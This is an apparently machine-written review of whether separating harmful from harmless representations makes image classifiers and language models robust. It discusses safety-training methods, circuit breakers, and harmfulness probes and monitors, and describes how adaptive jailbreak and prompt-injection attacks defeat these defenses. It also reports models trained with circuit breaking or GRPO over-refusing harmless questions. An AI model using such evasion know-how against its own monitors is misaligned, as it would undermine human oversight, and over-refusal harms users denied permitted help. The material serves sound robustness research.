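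Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changes in contrast fall outside the threat model that the network's developers trained it for. The developers' results for the original images may therefore be correct, but it would be a mistake to assume that those results, or distances that look normal, also cover slightly different images.

### Defenses that passed indirect tests

Computer vision researchers learned to distrust indirect signs of robustness after many defenses failed. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that an adaptive attacker could evade ten methods for detecting attacked images, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts.

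In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then examined nine defenses from one year of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Most attacks find harmful changes to an image by following the gradient, which indicates how each pixel affects the network's loss. Obfuscation can make the gradient useless without removing the harmful changes, so the search fails and the network looks robust. The researchers designed attacks that get around this problem and defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly.

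One of the seven detected attacked images by measuring how far an input was from its neighbors. It missed attacked images that the network classified with high confidence, even when the attacker didn't know the detector existed. Another changed how the network encoded pixel values. Combined with adversarial training, it was 80% accurate under its developers' own attack but 30% accurate under a better one, which was worse than adversarial training alone. The two defenses that held up both used forms of adversarial training, and their developers made modest claims. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of about 8/255.

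By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with adaptive tests by their own developers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

One of the 13 defenses is especially relevant to separation scores. It added random noise to an image and checked whether the gaps between the logits changed suspiciously. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks of size 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues created attacked images whose logits resembled those of ordinary images from another class, and adjusted them to withstand the noise. The attacks always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them. Any statistic based on logits will look normal if an attacker can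 reproduce normal logits. Reproducing them is harder against adversarially trained networks, so the detector might work better on those.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) detects attacked images using a Lipschitz constant, the limit used to calculate the safe radius. An attacker who can change an image only slightly can't push it far beyond the decision boundary, so its margin must stay small. Without the limit, a common type of gradient attack produces images with unusually large margins.

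Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms of obfuscated gradients as warning signs of a bad evaluation, such as random search succeeding where a gradient attack fails. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that others had begun to treat the absence of these symptoms as sufficient proof that a defense was sound, even though some defenses obfuscate gradients without showing any of the symptoms.

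The resulting rule is to state a threat model, make a specific claim that others can test, and then attack the finished defense with full knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues also recommend scoring each image by whichever attack works best on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 40% of images, with no overlap. Scoring the attacks separately gives 60% accuracy for each, but an attacker who can try both would reduce accuracy to 20%. Tramèr and colleagues add that no automated procedure can replace an attack tailored to the defense.

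A defense that passes such a test may still fail against a better attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* finds that no current defense is at once scalable, provably secure and robust in practice against the range of attacks that deployed systems face.

### What carries over to language models

Su and colleagues' standard networks disprove the general rule that well-separated groups make a network robust. Someone could still argue that the rule holds for language models, but they would have to identify a relevant difference between language models and image classifiers and test it.

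The operator of an image classifier doesn't know the true class of a new image, so they can't tell an altered dog image whose representation lands among the cats from a real cat. But the operator of a switchable language model knows which conditioned behavior they selected, so a monitor could detect when the model's representations moved into the harmful group while the constructive token was active. Separation might therefore be more useful for detecting attacks than for resisting them. The monitor would need adaptive testing, because an attacker might get a harmful answer while keeping the representations in the constructive group.

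Attack success rates on image classifiers don't predict how often jailbreaks will succeed on language models, even when a classifier's accuracy falls to 0% under perturbations of up to 8/255. Gradient search is harder on text because text changes one token at a time, but the attacker isn't limited to small changes.

Full neural collapse is also less likely in ordinary language model training. Papyan and colleagues used equal numbers of images per class and trained until the networks made almost no errors. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, some far more common than others, and the same text can have several reasonable continuations. Training on three conditioned behaviors with equal numbers of examples is closer to the image experiments, but the secret-token model's margin of 0.131 is far below the 1 that full collapse would give.

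Margin consistency is more promising, because researchers could adapt it to text. They could replace the input margin with the number of attempts an attacker needs to break a prompt, then attack a random sample of prompts and check whether those with smaller margins break after fewer attempts. They would have to repeat the check for each model, since even image networks with the same architecture and training data needed different cutoffs.

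## Comparisons across language models and training methods

The image experiments show that separation does not always make a model robust, but the two could still be correlated among language models. Researchers have trained the same language models by many methods, measured how far each version separates safe prompts from harmful ones, and counted how often attack prompts succeed. Attacks usually succeeded less often against the versions with more separation.

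Comparisons across language models and training methods provide the strongest evidence that clean separation indicates adversarial robustness. But they cover a few small models and fixed attack prompts, and some versions with nearly equal separation differed greatly in robustness. Methods that deliberately rearrange a model's representations have also blocked many known attacks, though an adaptive attacker defeated one prominent method every time.

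### Why safety training separates prompts

*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of where the separation comes from. In safety training, developers give a model examples of good answers to make more likely and bad answers to make less likely. The good answers come from one probability distribution, D⁺, and the bad ones from another, D⁻. The researchers show that several popular training methods in effect estimate a divergence between D⁺ and D⁻, which is a measure of how much the two distributions differ.

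The link runs through a quantity called the implicit reward,

r = β log(π(answer | prompt) / π₀(answer | prompt)),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and β is a positive constant. The reward is positive for answers that training has made more likely. The researchers' own method, the KL-divergence optimizer (KLDO), minimizes the loss

L = −(mean of r over good answers) + ln(mean of eʳ over bad answers).

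The lowest possible value of this loss is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between D⁺ and D⁻. According to Papernotes, a website that summarizes research papers, two older methods, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) and binary classifier optimization (BCO), correspond to other divergences in the same way.

The choice of divergence affects how strongly a method responds once good and bad answers already differ a lot. Suppose 90% of the good answers to a harmful prompt are refusals, compared with 10% of the bad ones, and then suppose the figures are 99% and 1%:

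| Method | Divergence | 90% and 10% | 99% and 1% | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Total variation | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 |
| BCO | Jensen–Shannon | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| KLDO | Kullback–Leibler | 1.76 | 4.50 | None |

The first two are close to their limits in the second case, while the third keeps growing. The divergence behind DPO also levels off, and the researchers give this as a reason for DPO's weaker safety results.

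To favor the right answers in a compliance–refusal dataset, a model has to distinguish safe prompts from harmful ones. For a safe prompt, the good answer helps the user and the bad one is a refusal, while for a harmful prompt the refusal is the good answer. According to conference slides by Haldar and colleagues, the model implicitly solves a classification problem, and this pushes the representations of the two kinds of prompt apart. Ordinary preference data contain less of this contrast, because both answers to a prompt may be helpful or both may be refusals.

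The theory therefore explains why safety training produces separation, but it does not show that separation produces robustness. It describes a model that has fully learned its training data, and an attacker can write a harmful prompt unlike anything in that data.

### How strong is the relationship?

The researchers represented each prompt by the model's activations at the prompt's last token, and measured the Bhattacharyya distance between the safe and harmful groups. They tested four training methods on five models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Papernotes gives these results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

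| Method | Separation | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, SALAD | ToxiGen accuracy | Overall robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.10 | 4.62% | 59.13% | 45.91% | 5.59 |
| KTO | 4.25 | 0.96% | 56.90% | 53.48% | 41.83 |
| BCO | 11.77 | 0.58% | 45.42% | 53.83% | 76.01 |
| KLDO | 9.19 | 0.19% | 49.78% | 56.97% | 92.04 |

AdvBench and SALAD are collections of harmful requests and attacks. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognize toxic statements. Across the five models, separation had a correlation of −0.82 with attack success on SALAD and 0.70 with overall robustness. The first correlation means that a straight-line fit to separation accounts for about two thirds of the variation in attack success.

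BCO and KLDO are an exception to the pattern. BCO separated the prompts more than KLDO did but had a much lower overall score. On SALAD alone, BCO did better, as its separation would predict. KLDO did better on ToxiGen, which doesn't involve an attack, and on AdvBench, where the difference was 0.39 percentage points. The exception is therefore stronger evidence against using separation to measure general safety than against using it to predict SALAD results.

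The training data also had a large effect. With KLDO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, switching from preference data to compliance–refusal data raised separation from 3.34 to 9.19 and overall robustness from 60.76 to 92.04. On a Llama 3.2 model, the same switch raised separation only from 4.53 to 5.75, but robustness rose from 31.10 to 95.02. Separation and robustness increased together in both models, but the Llama model gained more robustness from a smaller increase in separation.

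Separation is also a poor predictor of whether any particular attack will succeed. If two groups are equally common and their Bhattacharyya distance is D, the best possible classifier misclassifies at most ½e⁻ᴰ of prompts. For the KLDO model's distance of 9.19, that is about one prompt in 20,000, though the limit is rough because the distance is estimated from a sample. Yet half of the SALAD attacks succeeded against this model. Either those prompts did not resemble the harmful prompts in the sample, or the model answered them even though it placed them in the harmful group.

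### From indicator to robustness metric

Claims about the distance measure have varied. In their February 2025 preprint, Haldar and colleagues called the distance a statistically significant indicator of "resilience against jailbreak attacks". In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, they called it an indicator of model safety. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) then used the distance itself as a robustness metric in *f-GRPO & Beyond*.

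Their study is useful because it compares many more methods on the same models. They trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B in 22 ways each. Nine methods used fixed examples of good and bad answers. Seven used only the model's own answers, which a separate reward model scored. These included group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes above-average answers more likely, and six variants based on divergences. The other six methods were hybrids. The averages for each group of methods were:

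| Training | Separation, 7B | SALAD attack success, 7B | Separation, 1.5B | SALAD attack success, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 10.4 | 45.1% | 12.0 | 45.0% |
| Hybrid | 13.3 | 31.5% | 13.7 | 44.5% |
| The model's own answers | 5.1 | 59.0% | 3.7 | 70.2% |

Across all 22 methods, the correlation between separation and SALAD attack success is −0.75 for the larger model and −0.73 for the smaller one. It is also negative within every group of methods on both models, ranging from −0.92 to −0.21. This is good evidence that the relationship doesn't just reflect a difference between two styles of training.

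But a developer who used separation to choose between two models could be badly misled. On the 1.5B model, two hybrid methods produced separations of 12.42 and 12.48, while SALAD attacks succeeded 62.7% of the time against the first and 9.9% against the second. On the 7B model, two of the methods that used the model's own answers produced separations of 6.31 and 6.44, and attack success rates were 17.0% and 70.4%.

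Training the 7B model with the Pearson χ² divergence gave similar protection in all three groups, with attack success between 14.7% and 17.0%, even though separation ranged from 6.31 to 17.33. But on the 1.5B model, the χ² version with the least separation was also by far the easiest to attack.

Haldar, Mei and colleagues also included separation in their robustness score. They rescaled it to 0–100 and averaged it with ToxiGen accuracy and resistance to two sets of attacks. High separation alone can therefore give a model a quarter of the available points, even if it resists no attacks. On the 7B model, the hybrid method with the highest separation scored 81.1, while the χ² method, with a separation of 6.31, scored 65.8. Without separation, their order reverses, with scores of 74.7 and 79.5 respectively. Using the combined score to test whether separation predicts robustness would therefore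 partly compare separation with itself.

The attack result for the 1.5B model trained with GRPO is hard to interpret. The researchers report that this training made the model refuse even safe prompts, including a question about recycling. It should therefore be difficult to attack, yet 96.6% of SALAD attacks succeeded. The attack prompts may have overcome its refusals, or the scoring may have counted refusals as successful attacks. Leaving out this model weakens the correlation only slightly, from −0.73 to −0.69.

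### Too little separation, or too much

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) present *DeepSight*, an open-source toolkit for testing model safety, and compare internal measurements of existing models with benchmark results. They examine the representations of 11 models and score separation as the distance between the average safe representation and the average harmful one.

Mistral-Small-24B scored only 1.89, which, according to the paper, led directly to systematic failures of its defenses. The paper cites the model's 26.74% on Flames, a set of adversarial prompts in Chinese. This claim is based on only one model, whose ability in Chinese may have affected the result.

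Zhang, Guo and colleagues also conclude that too much separation is harmful. They connect Gemma-3-27B's separation score of 2,998.57 to its 71.93% on SALAD and its 39.87% on MedHallu, a test of recognizing medical falsehoods. This explanation again rests on one model, and MedHallu does not measure resistance to attack. If both very low and very high scores can explain poor results, nobody can test the measure without a stated range of good scores, which they do not give.

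The scores of 1.89 and 2,998.57 may not be comparable, because a model with larger activations will have larger distances between them. Multiplying every activation in a layer by 1,000 would multiply this separation score by 1,000 but wouldn't change the overlap between the groups. Dividing each distance by the spread within the groups would remove this problem, and the Bhattacharyya distance already takes spread into account.

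Another of the toolkit's measures, which scores how distinctly a model encodes safe and unsafe behavior, gives some support for a link between this separation and robustness. Qwen2.5-72B scored 951.76 on this measure and had a HarmBench safety score of 86.97%. InternLM3-8B scored 285.37, which the researchers associate with weaker resistance. But Qwen2.5-72B is nine times as large and was trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of its representations.

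### What could produce the correlation without causation

Better safety data may increase both separation and robustness by teaching a model to recognize more harmful requests and refuse them more reliably. The two would then rise together even if separation did nothing to stop an attack. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same data for the same time, adding a term to one copy's loss that increases separation. If separation itself protects the model, that copy should be harder to attack.

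The number of data points also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the study by Haldar, Wang and colleagues, five models, each in its original form and after each of four training methods, would give 25 points. But versions of the same model share their architecture and original training, so the points are not independent. A correlation of −0.82 from five independent points would have a p-value of about 0.09, compared with the reported value of less than 0.001. The true strength of the evidence is probably somewhere in between. Repeating the 22-method comparison on several unrelated model families would give better evidence than adding more versions of Qwen.

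Untrained models can inflate a correlation as well. Suppose four trained models have separations of 9, 10, 11 and 12, and attacks succeed against them 10%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the time. The correlation is zero. Adding an untrained model with a separation of 2 and an attack success rate of 90% changes it to −0.95. Separation would distinguish trained models from untrained ones but wouldn't help anyone choose among the trained ones. This objection largely doesn't apply to the *f-GRPO* correlations, which remain strong with only trained models.

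They do not address the choice of attacks. SALAD uses the same prompts for every model, whatever its weaknesses. The experiments with GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B showed that a large difference between models on fixed attacks can nearly disappear when an attacker adapts to each one. The direct remedy is to recalculate the correlation using an adaptive attacker with the same budget against every model.

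Researchers should also compare models that refuse harmless requests at similarly low rates. A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing almost everything, which may raise or lower its separation depending on how it was trained to refuse. Experiments within a single model, where the ranking can reverse, provide a further check on comparisons between models.

### Training for separation

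Some defenses change representations on purpose, so they come closer to testing cause and effect. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, try to interrupt a model as it begins to produce harmful text. They compare the model's representation of a harmful answer with the original model's representation of the same answer, and train the model until the two are perpendicular. The loss for harmful text is

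max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)),

where h_old and h_new are the two representations. It falls to zero once the angle between them reaches 90 degrees. A second loss keeps the representations of harmless text close to where they were. So this method separates new harmful representations from old ones, which isn't the same as separating harmful prompts from safe ones.

Zou and colleagues argue that the defense doesn't depend on anticipating particular attacks, because any successful attack must make the model produce harmful text, which will trigger the circuit breaker. This argument holds only if harmful text written under attack always produces representations similar to those in the training data, which is a version of the missing premise about unsampled inputs.

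In the initial results, the average success rate over ten tests, nine of them attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. The tests included attacks that the training hadn't covered, and one in which the attacker could alter the model's input vectors directly. The success rate of that attack on Llama fell from 80.4% to 9.6%. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell only from 8.05 to 8.00.

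The method had a drawback that these averages don't reflect. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that circuit breaking made models refuse many harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as the effects of methamphetamine on the body. The representations of these "boundary-safe" questions and their answers were mixed in with those of harmful ones, so the training disrupted both.

X-Boundary keeps the two circuit-breaking losses and adds a third, which pushes the representations of refusals to harmful requests away from those of boundary-safe answers. The other losses move most harmful representations toward those refusals, so the third one separates harmful material from boundary-safe material as well. The researchers tested both methods with three published attacks that unfold over several messages, and with four sets of harmless prompts. The averages were:

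| Model | Defense | Attack success | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Circuit breaking | 9.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | X-Boundary | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 59.2% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Circuit breaking | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | X-Boundary | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 53.2% | 12.1% |
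| Mistral-7B | Circuit breaking | 12.8% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | X-Boundary | 14.5% | 19.8% |

This is close to the controlled comparison that could rule out a common cause. The extra separation improved the models' ability to tell harmful questions from harmless ones that look similar and greatly reduced mistaken refusals, but it didn't make the models harder to attack. Across the nine pairings of a model with an attack, X-Boundary had a higher attack success rate than circuit breaking in seven and the same rate in two. The differences were small, and an operator might accept them in exchange for a more useful model.

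The comparison is a limited test of separation in general because X-Boundary separates harmful text from only one difficult kind of safe text. Other kinds of separation might affect attacks differently. The three attacks also were not designed to defeat X-Boundary, so an attacker who knows how it works might succeed more often than they did.

### Circuit breakers under stronger attack

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024), an outside researcher, repeated the input-vector attack on circuit breakers with a few simple changes and succeeded every time. The attack requires access to the model's internals and can use vectors that don't match any real word, so Schwinn cautions that the result might not carry over to realistic attacks on language models. It does show that the earlier 9.6% success rate reflected the strength of the attack as much as that of the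 defense.

Nasr and colleagues later tested circuit breakers with a text-only attack. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, with feedback on how well each one worked. This attacker succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried. Rearranging the model's representations had blocked the attacks in the original evaluation, but other prompts could still produce harmful answers.

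The other defenses in their study show that circuit breakers were not an isolated case. Several had similarly large gaps between their results on fixed attacks and on adaptive ones:

| Defense | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted parts of a prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
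| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist hidden instructions | 2% | 96% |

The researchers used a different attack for each defense, choosing whichever method they thought most likely to defeat it. They set no tight limit on computing power, and checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just fooled the automated judge. The results show that an attacker with enough resources can get past the defenses, but not what resources an ordinary user would need. Nasr and colleagues also warn against ranking the defenses by these figures, because the benchmarks differed.

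Knowing how a defense worked helped attackers, but it wasn't always necessary. The MELON defense runs a model a second time with a different task and checks whether it still tries to take the same actions. An attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses that people find. In a competition, more than 500 participants together succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of the same scenarios.

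PIGuard, a filter that looks for hidden instructions, let 71% of the automated attacks through, while the three other filters that Nasr and colleagues tested each let through more than 90%. They also point out that adversarial training has produced real robustness in image classifiers, but only when developers generate new attacks throughout training instead of using a fixed collection. Even then, it protects only against the kinds of attack used in training.

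The activation-consistency training described earlier gives a more hopeful result for language models, since it stopped nearly all of a trained attacker's attempts against GPT-OSS-20B. Like circuit breakers, it works on a model's internal activations, so changing representations may still be useful even though circuit breakers failed. The evidence for its robustness comes from attacking the model after training, and measuring separation couldn't have provided that evidence.

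## What probes detect when they separate harmful from harmless prompts

In the training comparisons, researchers measured how far apart a model's representations of safe and harmful prompts were. That distance is hard to interpret because the harmful prompts in research datasets differ from the harmless ones in vocabulary, phrasing and punctuation as well as harmfulness, and any of these differences could produce it. Researchers can investigate which ones do by using probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a model's representations.

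Probes often separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly when the prompts are like those they were trained on. But many rely largely on the prompts' wording, and miss harmful requests that are disguised or come from another dataset. Better probes are useful enough for Google DeepMind to run on its Gemini models, though the probe it studied most closely still missed about two fifths of rewritten attacks. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model would withstand attack.

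### Training and checking a probe

To train a probe, researchers collect prompts and label each one harmful or harmless. They run the prompts through the model without changing its weights and record a representation h for each. This is usually the vector of activations at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt. A linear probe computes

score = w · h + b

and labels the prompt harmful if the score is above zero. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the scores fit the labels. In a simpler version, w is just the average harmful representation minus the average harmless one.

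The researchers then test the probe on prompts they held back. This step is essential because a linear probe can fit almost any labels if the representations have enough coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B's representations have 4,096, so a probe trained on 800 prompts could normally separate the two classes perfectly, even if the researchers had labeled the prompts by tossing a coin.

The standard check on a probe's flexibility is a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 for probes that label individual words. If the real task is to tell nouns from verbs, the control task gives each word a fixed arbitrary label, so a probe can do well only by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A researcher could adapt this to prompts by assigning an arbitrary label to each opening word and giving every prompt the label of its opening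 word. If a probe scored 98% on harmfulness and 95% on the control task, its selectivity would be only 3 points, and the 98% might mostly reflect the probe's ability to memorize. If it scored 60% on the control task, harmfulness would have to be much easier to read from the representations than an arbitrary label.

But a control task can't reveal a shortcut that is correlated with the real labels. If most of the harmful prompts contain words such as "bomb" or "hack", a very simple probe can respond to those words and will do well on the real task and badly on the control. To find such a shortcut, researchers have to reword prompts without changing whether they are harmful, or make harmful prompts harmless with as few other changes as possible.

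A probe that passes all these checks may still respond to something the model doesn't use. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, summarized the same activations in two ways, by the last token and by the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt. Each summary gave a direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, but the two directions were about 73 degrees apart. Removing the last-token direction from the activations barely affected detection by the other method. There was therefore no single "harmfulness direction", and good detection couldn't show which direction, if either, influenced the model's answers.

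Researchers have to intervene on a model's activations to find out whether its behavior depends on the direction a probe has found. They can push the activations along that direction and see whether the behavior changes, or remove the direction and see whether the behavior remains.

### Words, punctuation and phrasing

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were 98.8% to 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but less accurate on other datasets. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 percentage points on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. One probe for Gemma-3-27B flagged none of the HarmBench requests.

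Each of these test sets contains only one kind of prompt, so an accuracy of 0% doesn't show that a probe is worse than guessing. A probe that labeled everything harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on HarmBench. The Gemma probe came close to this, labeling all the HarmBench prompts and 90% of the Dolly prompts harmless. Its cutoff had clearly stopped working, but it may still have scored HarmBench requests higher than most harmless prompts.

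AUROC measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones without using a cutoff, and probes can transfer much better by this measure. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. On HarmBench and Alpaca prompts, the directions averaged an AUROC of 0.961 across 12 small models. Wang and colleagues used different training data and models, so the change of measure may not explain the whole disagreement. A deployed monitor still needs a cutoff, and the operator can't choose a new one for an attack they haven't seen.

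Llorente-Saguer first had to remove a difference in punctuation between the two datasets. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a punctuation mark, and almost none of the Alpaca prompts did. A classifier using only the final punctuation would have had an AUROC above 0.99 on these datasets.

Vocabulary alone separates harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as a probe does. Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier on counts of words and short phrases, without access to a language model. It was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets, and usually above 95%. A probe's near-perfect score on these datasets therefore doesn't require understanding harm. But the similar scores don't prove that probes use vocabulary, because two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons.

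In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless but kept the structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. Both versions were harmless, so the probes must have been responding to the phrasing. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful. These prompts use alarming words in innocent questions, such as how to kill a Python process.

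The cleaned prompts were not perfect controls. The researchers asked for replacement words that looked or sounded like the originals, which can produce odd English, as in the bread example. Rephrasing could have removed this oddness along with the suspicious structure. But even if the probe was reacting to odd English, it was still not detecting harm.

When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models to classify prompts, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. These models could therefore recognize harmful requests, but the probes that failed hadn't learned to use the relevant information. A probe's score can underestimate what a model recognizes if the probe is bad, or overestimate it if the test prompts are familiar.

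*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered the AUROC of probes on several models from 1.0 to below 0.10. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the harmless prompt scores higher in more than 90% of harmful-harmless pairs, so the probe still separates the two groups but puts them in the wrong order. Measures such as the silhouette and the Bhattacharyya distance don't depend on order, so they could stay high despite the reversal. The paper proposes training probes on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, which helped substantially in a small pilot study.

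### Separation before safety training

If a probe can succeed by detecting words, it may work without a trained language model. In an exploratory LessWrong post, Maruyama and Pace tested this on 39 publicly released training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from near the random starting weights to the finished chat model. For each checkpoint, they computed the direction from the average representation of harmless prompts to that of harmful prompts, separately for seven kinds of harm, such as violence and financial crime.

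AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints and stayed near its maximum throughout training. Even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about violence or fraud, gives different words different vectors, and a linear direction can use those differences to separate the prompts.

The researchers then had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. At the early checkpoints, AUROC fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8. It rose unevenly during training and was high again by the final stages. The finished model's representations therefore contained something more general than a list of words, but the researchers could not have determined from the original test when it appeared.

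A developer can't attribute well-separated representations in a safety-trained model to the safety training without testing the same model before that training. In several comparisons, the difference is small. Wang and colleagues trained probes on base models, which have learned only to predict text, and on their instruction-tuned versions. On AdvBench, the base-model probes caught a larger share of harmful prompts for Llama (46.7% against 41.7%) and Qwen (45.7% against 43.4%), and a slightly smaller share for Gemma (33.1% against 34.2%). In Llorente-Saguer's study, AUROC varied by at most 0.013 among a base model, its tuned version and a copy whose refusals had been disabled.

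These results are compatible with Haldar and colleagues' finding that safety training increases separation. AUROC can't rise above 1, while the Bhattacharyya distance they measured can keep growing after the groups have almost stopped overlapping. Training may therefore increase the distance between groups that a probe could already distinguish. A fair measure of its effect would be the increase in separation over the base model, on prompts that differ in meaning but not in wording.

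Maruyama and Pace also used directions from different checkpoints to steer the finished model. Directions from late in pretraining, before the model learned to follow instructions, changed its refusal rate modestly, and directions from later stages changed it much more. One explanation is that the later training trained the model to use information it already encoded. But the representations also shifted between these stages, so the older directions may have fit the finished model less well.

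### Disguised requests and unfamiliar attacks

An attacker usually doesn't send a harmful request in plain form. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested what happens to probes when the request is part of a longer jailbreak, such as a role-play. The probes were modeled on SafeSwitch, a system that reads the representation at the last token of the prompt and activates a refusal mechanism if the probe detects danger. Doda trained them on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests with and without jailbreak templates. The probes flagged these shares of the prompts:

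| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

A lower cutoff would catch more jailbreaks but flag even more harmless prompts. Making the probe's internal layer 16 times as wide didn't solve the problem either, since it raised detection for Llama to 78.0% but lowered it for OLMo3 to 55.7%.

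Doda attributes the missed jailbreaks to the signal fading before the end of the prompt. When Doda applied the same probes at every token, they fired on the harmful request in all 279 missed jailbreaks where a program could locate it. This is limited evidence for the explanation, because the probes fired somewhere in nearly any text. A rule that flagged a prompt if any token scored above the cutoff caught every jailbreak but also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. For Llama, the highest score in a harmless prompt averaged 0.998, compared with 0.229 at the last token.

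The sequence of representations was more informative than any single position. Doda fitted two hidden Markov models, which treat a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved states. One described harmful prompts and the other harmless ones. A new prompt with T tokens received the score

s = (1/T) × [log p(sequence | harmful) − log p(sequence | harmless)],

which is positive if the harmful model explains the sequence better. This method flagged 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and 6% to 15% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so it beat the last-token probes on both counts.

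The jailbreak templates made the prompts longer and stranger, which might account for some of the method's success. Putting harmless requests into the same templates would show whether it detects the request or the template. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool and leaves adaptive attacks to future work.

Probes can also fail on a kind of attack that was missing from their training data. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts of 35 types. All the attempts sought harmful answers, so the researchers trained probes to predict which would succeed. Half the examples in each dataset were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On types of attack included in the training data, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

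The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attack types out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted type was typically below 70% and often below 50%. The main exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, for which the probes transferred better. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. If so, a clean boundary between the successes and failures of 34 attacks may be useless against a new one.

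Although the probes failed to predict new attacks, they had found features that affect the model's behavior. When the researchers used a nonlinear probe to push a model's activations toward those of successful jailbreaks, the success rate of plain harmful requests nearly doubled. Pushing the activations the other way protected the model about as well as supervised safety fine-tuning.

### How AUROC hides false alarms

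Harmful prompts are rare in ordinary use, so a monitor has to keep its false-alarm rate very low. AUROC gives equal weight to every possible cutoff, including many that no operator would accept. Llorente-Saguer therefore also measured the share of harmful prompts that several classifiers caught when they wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones:

| Classifier | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
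| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probes, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard (a probe) | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmless prompts and 10 harmful ones in a day. At a 1% false-alarm rate, ShieldGemma would flag 100 harmless prompts and about 3 harmful ones. Reviewers would have to read about 103 prompts to find those 3, and about 7 harmful prompts would get through. At the same false-alarm rate, WildGuard would catch practically all 10, but only about one in 11 flagged prompts would be harmful.

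The AUROC of 0.939 is consistent with this result. It means, on average, a harmful prompt scores above 9,390 of the harmless prompts and below the other 610. An operator who can tolerate only 100 false alarms has to set the cutoff above most of those 610 prompts.

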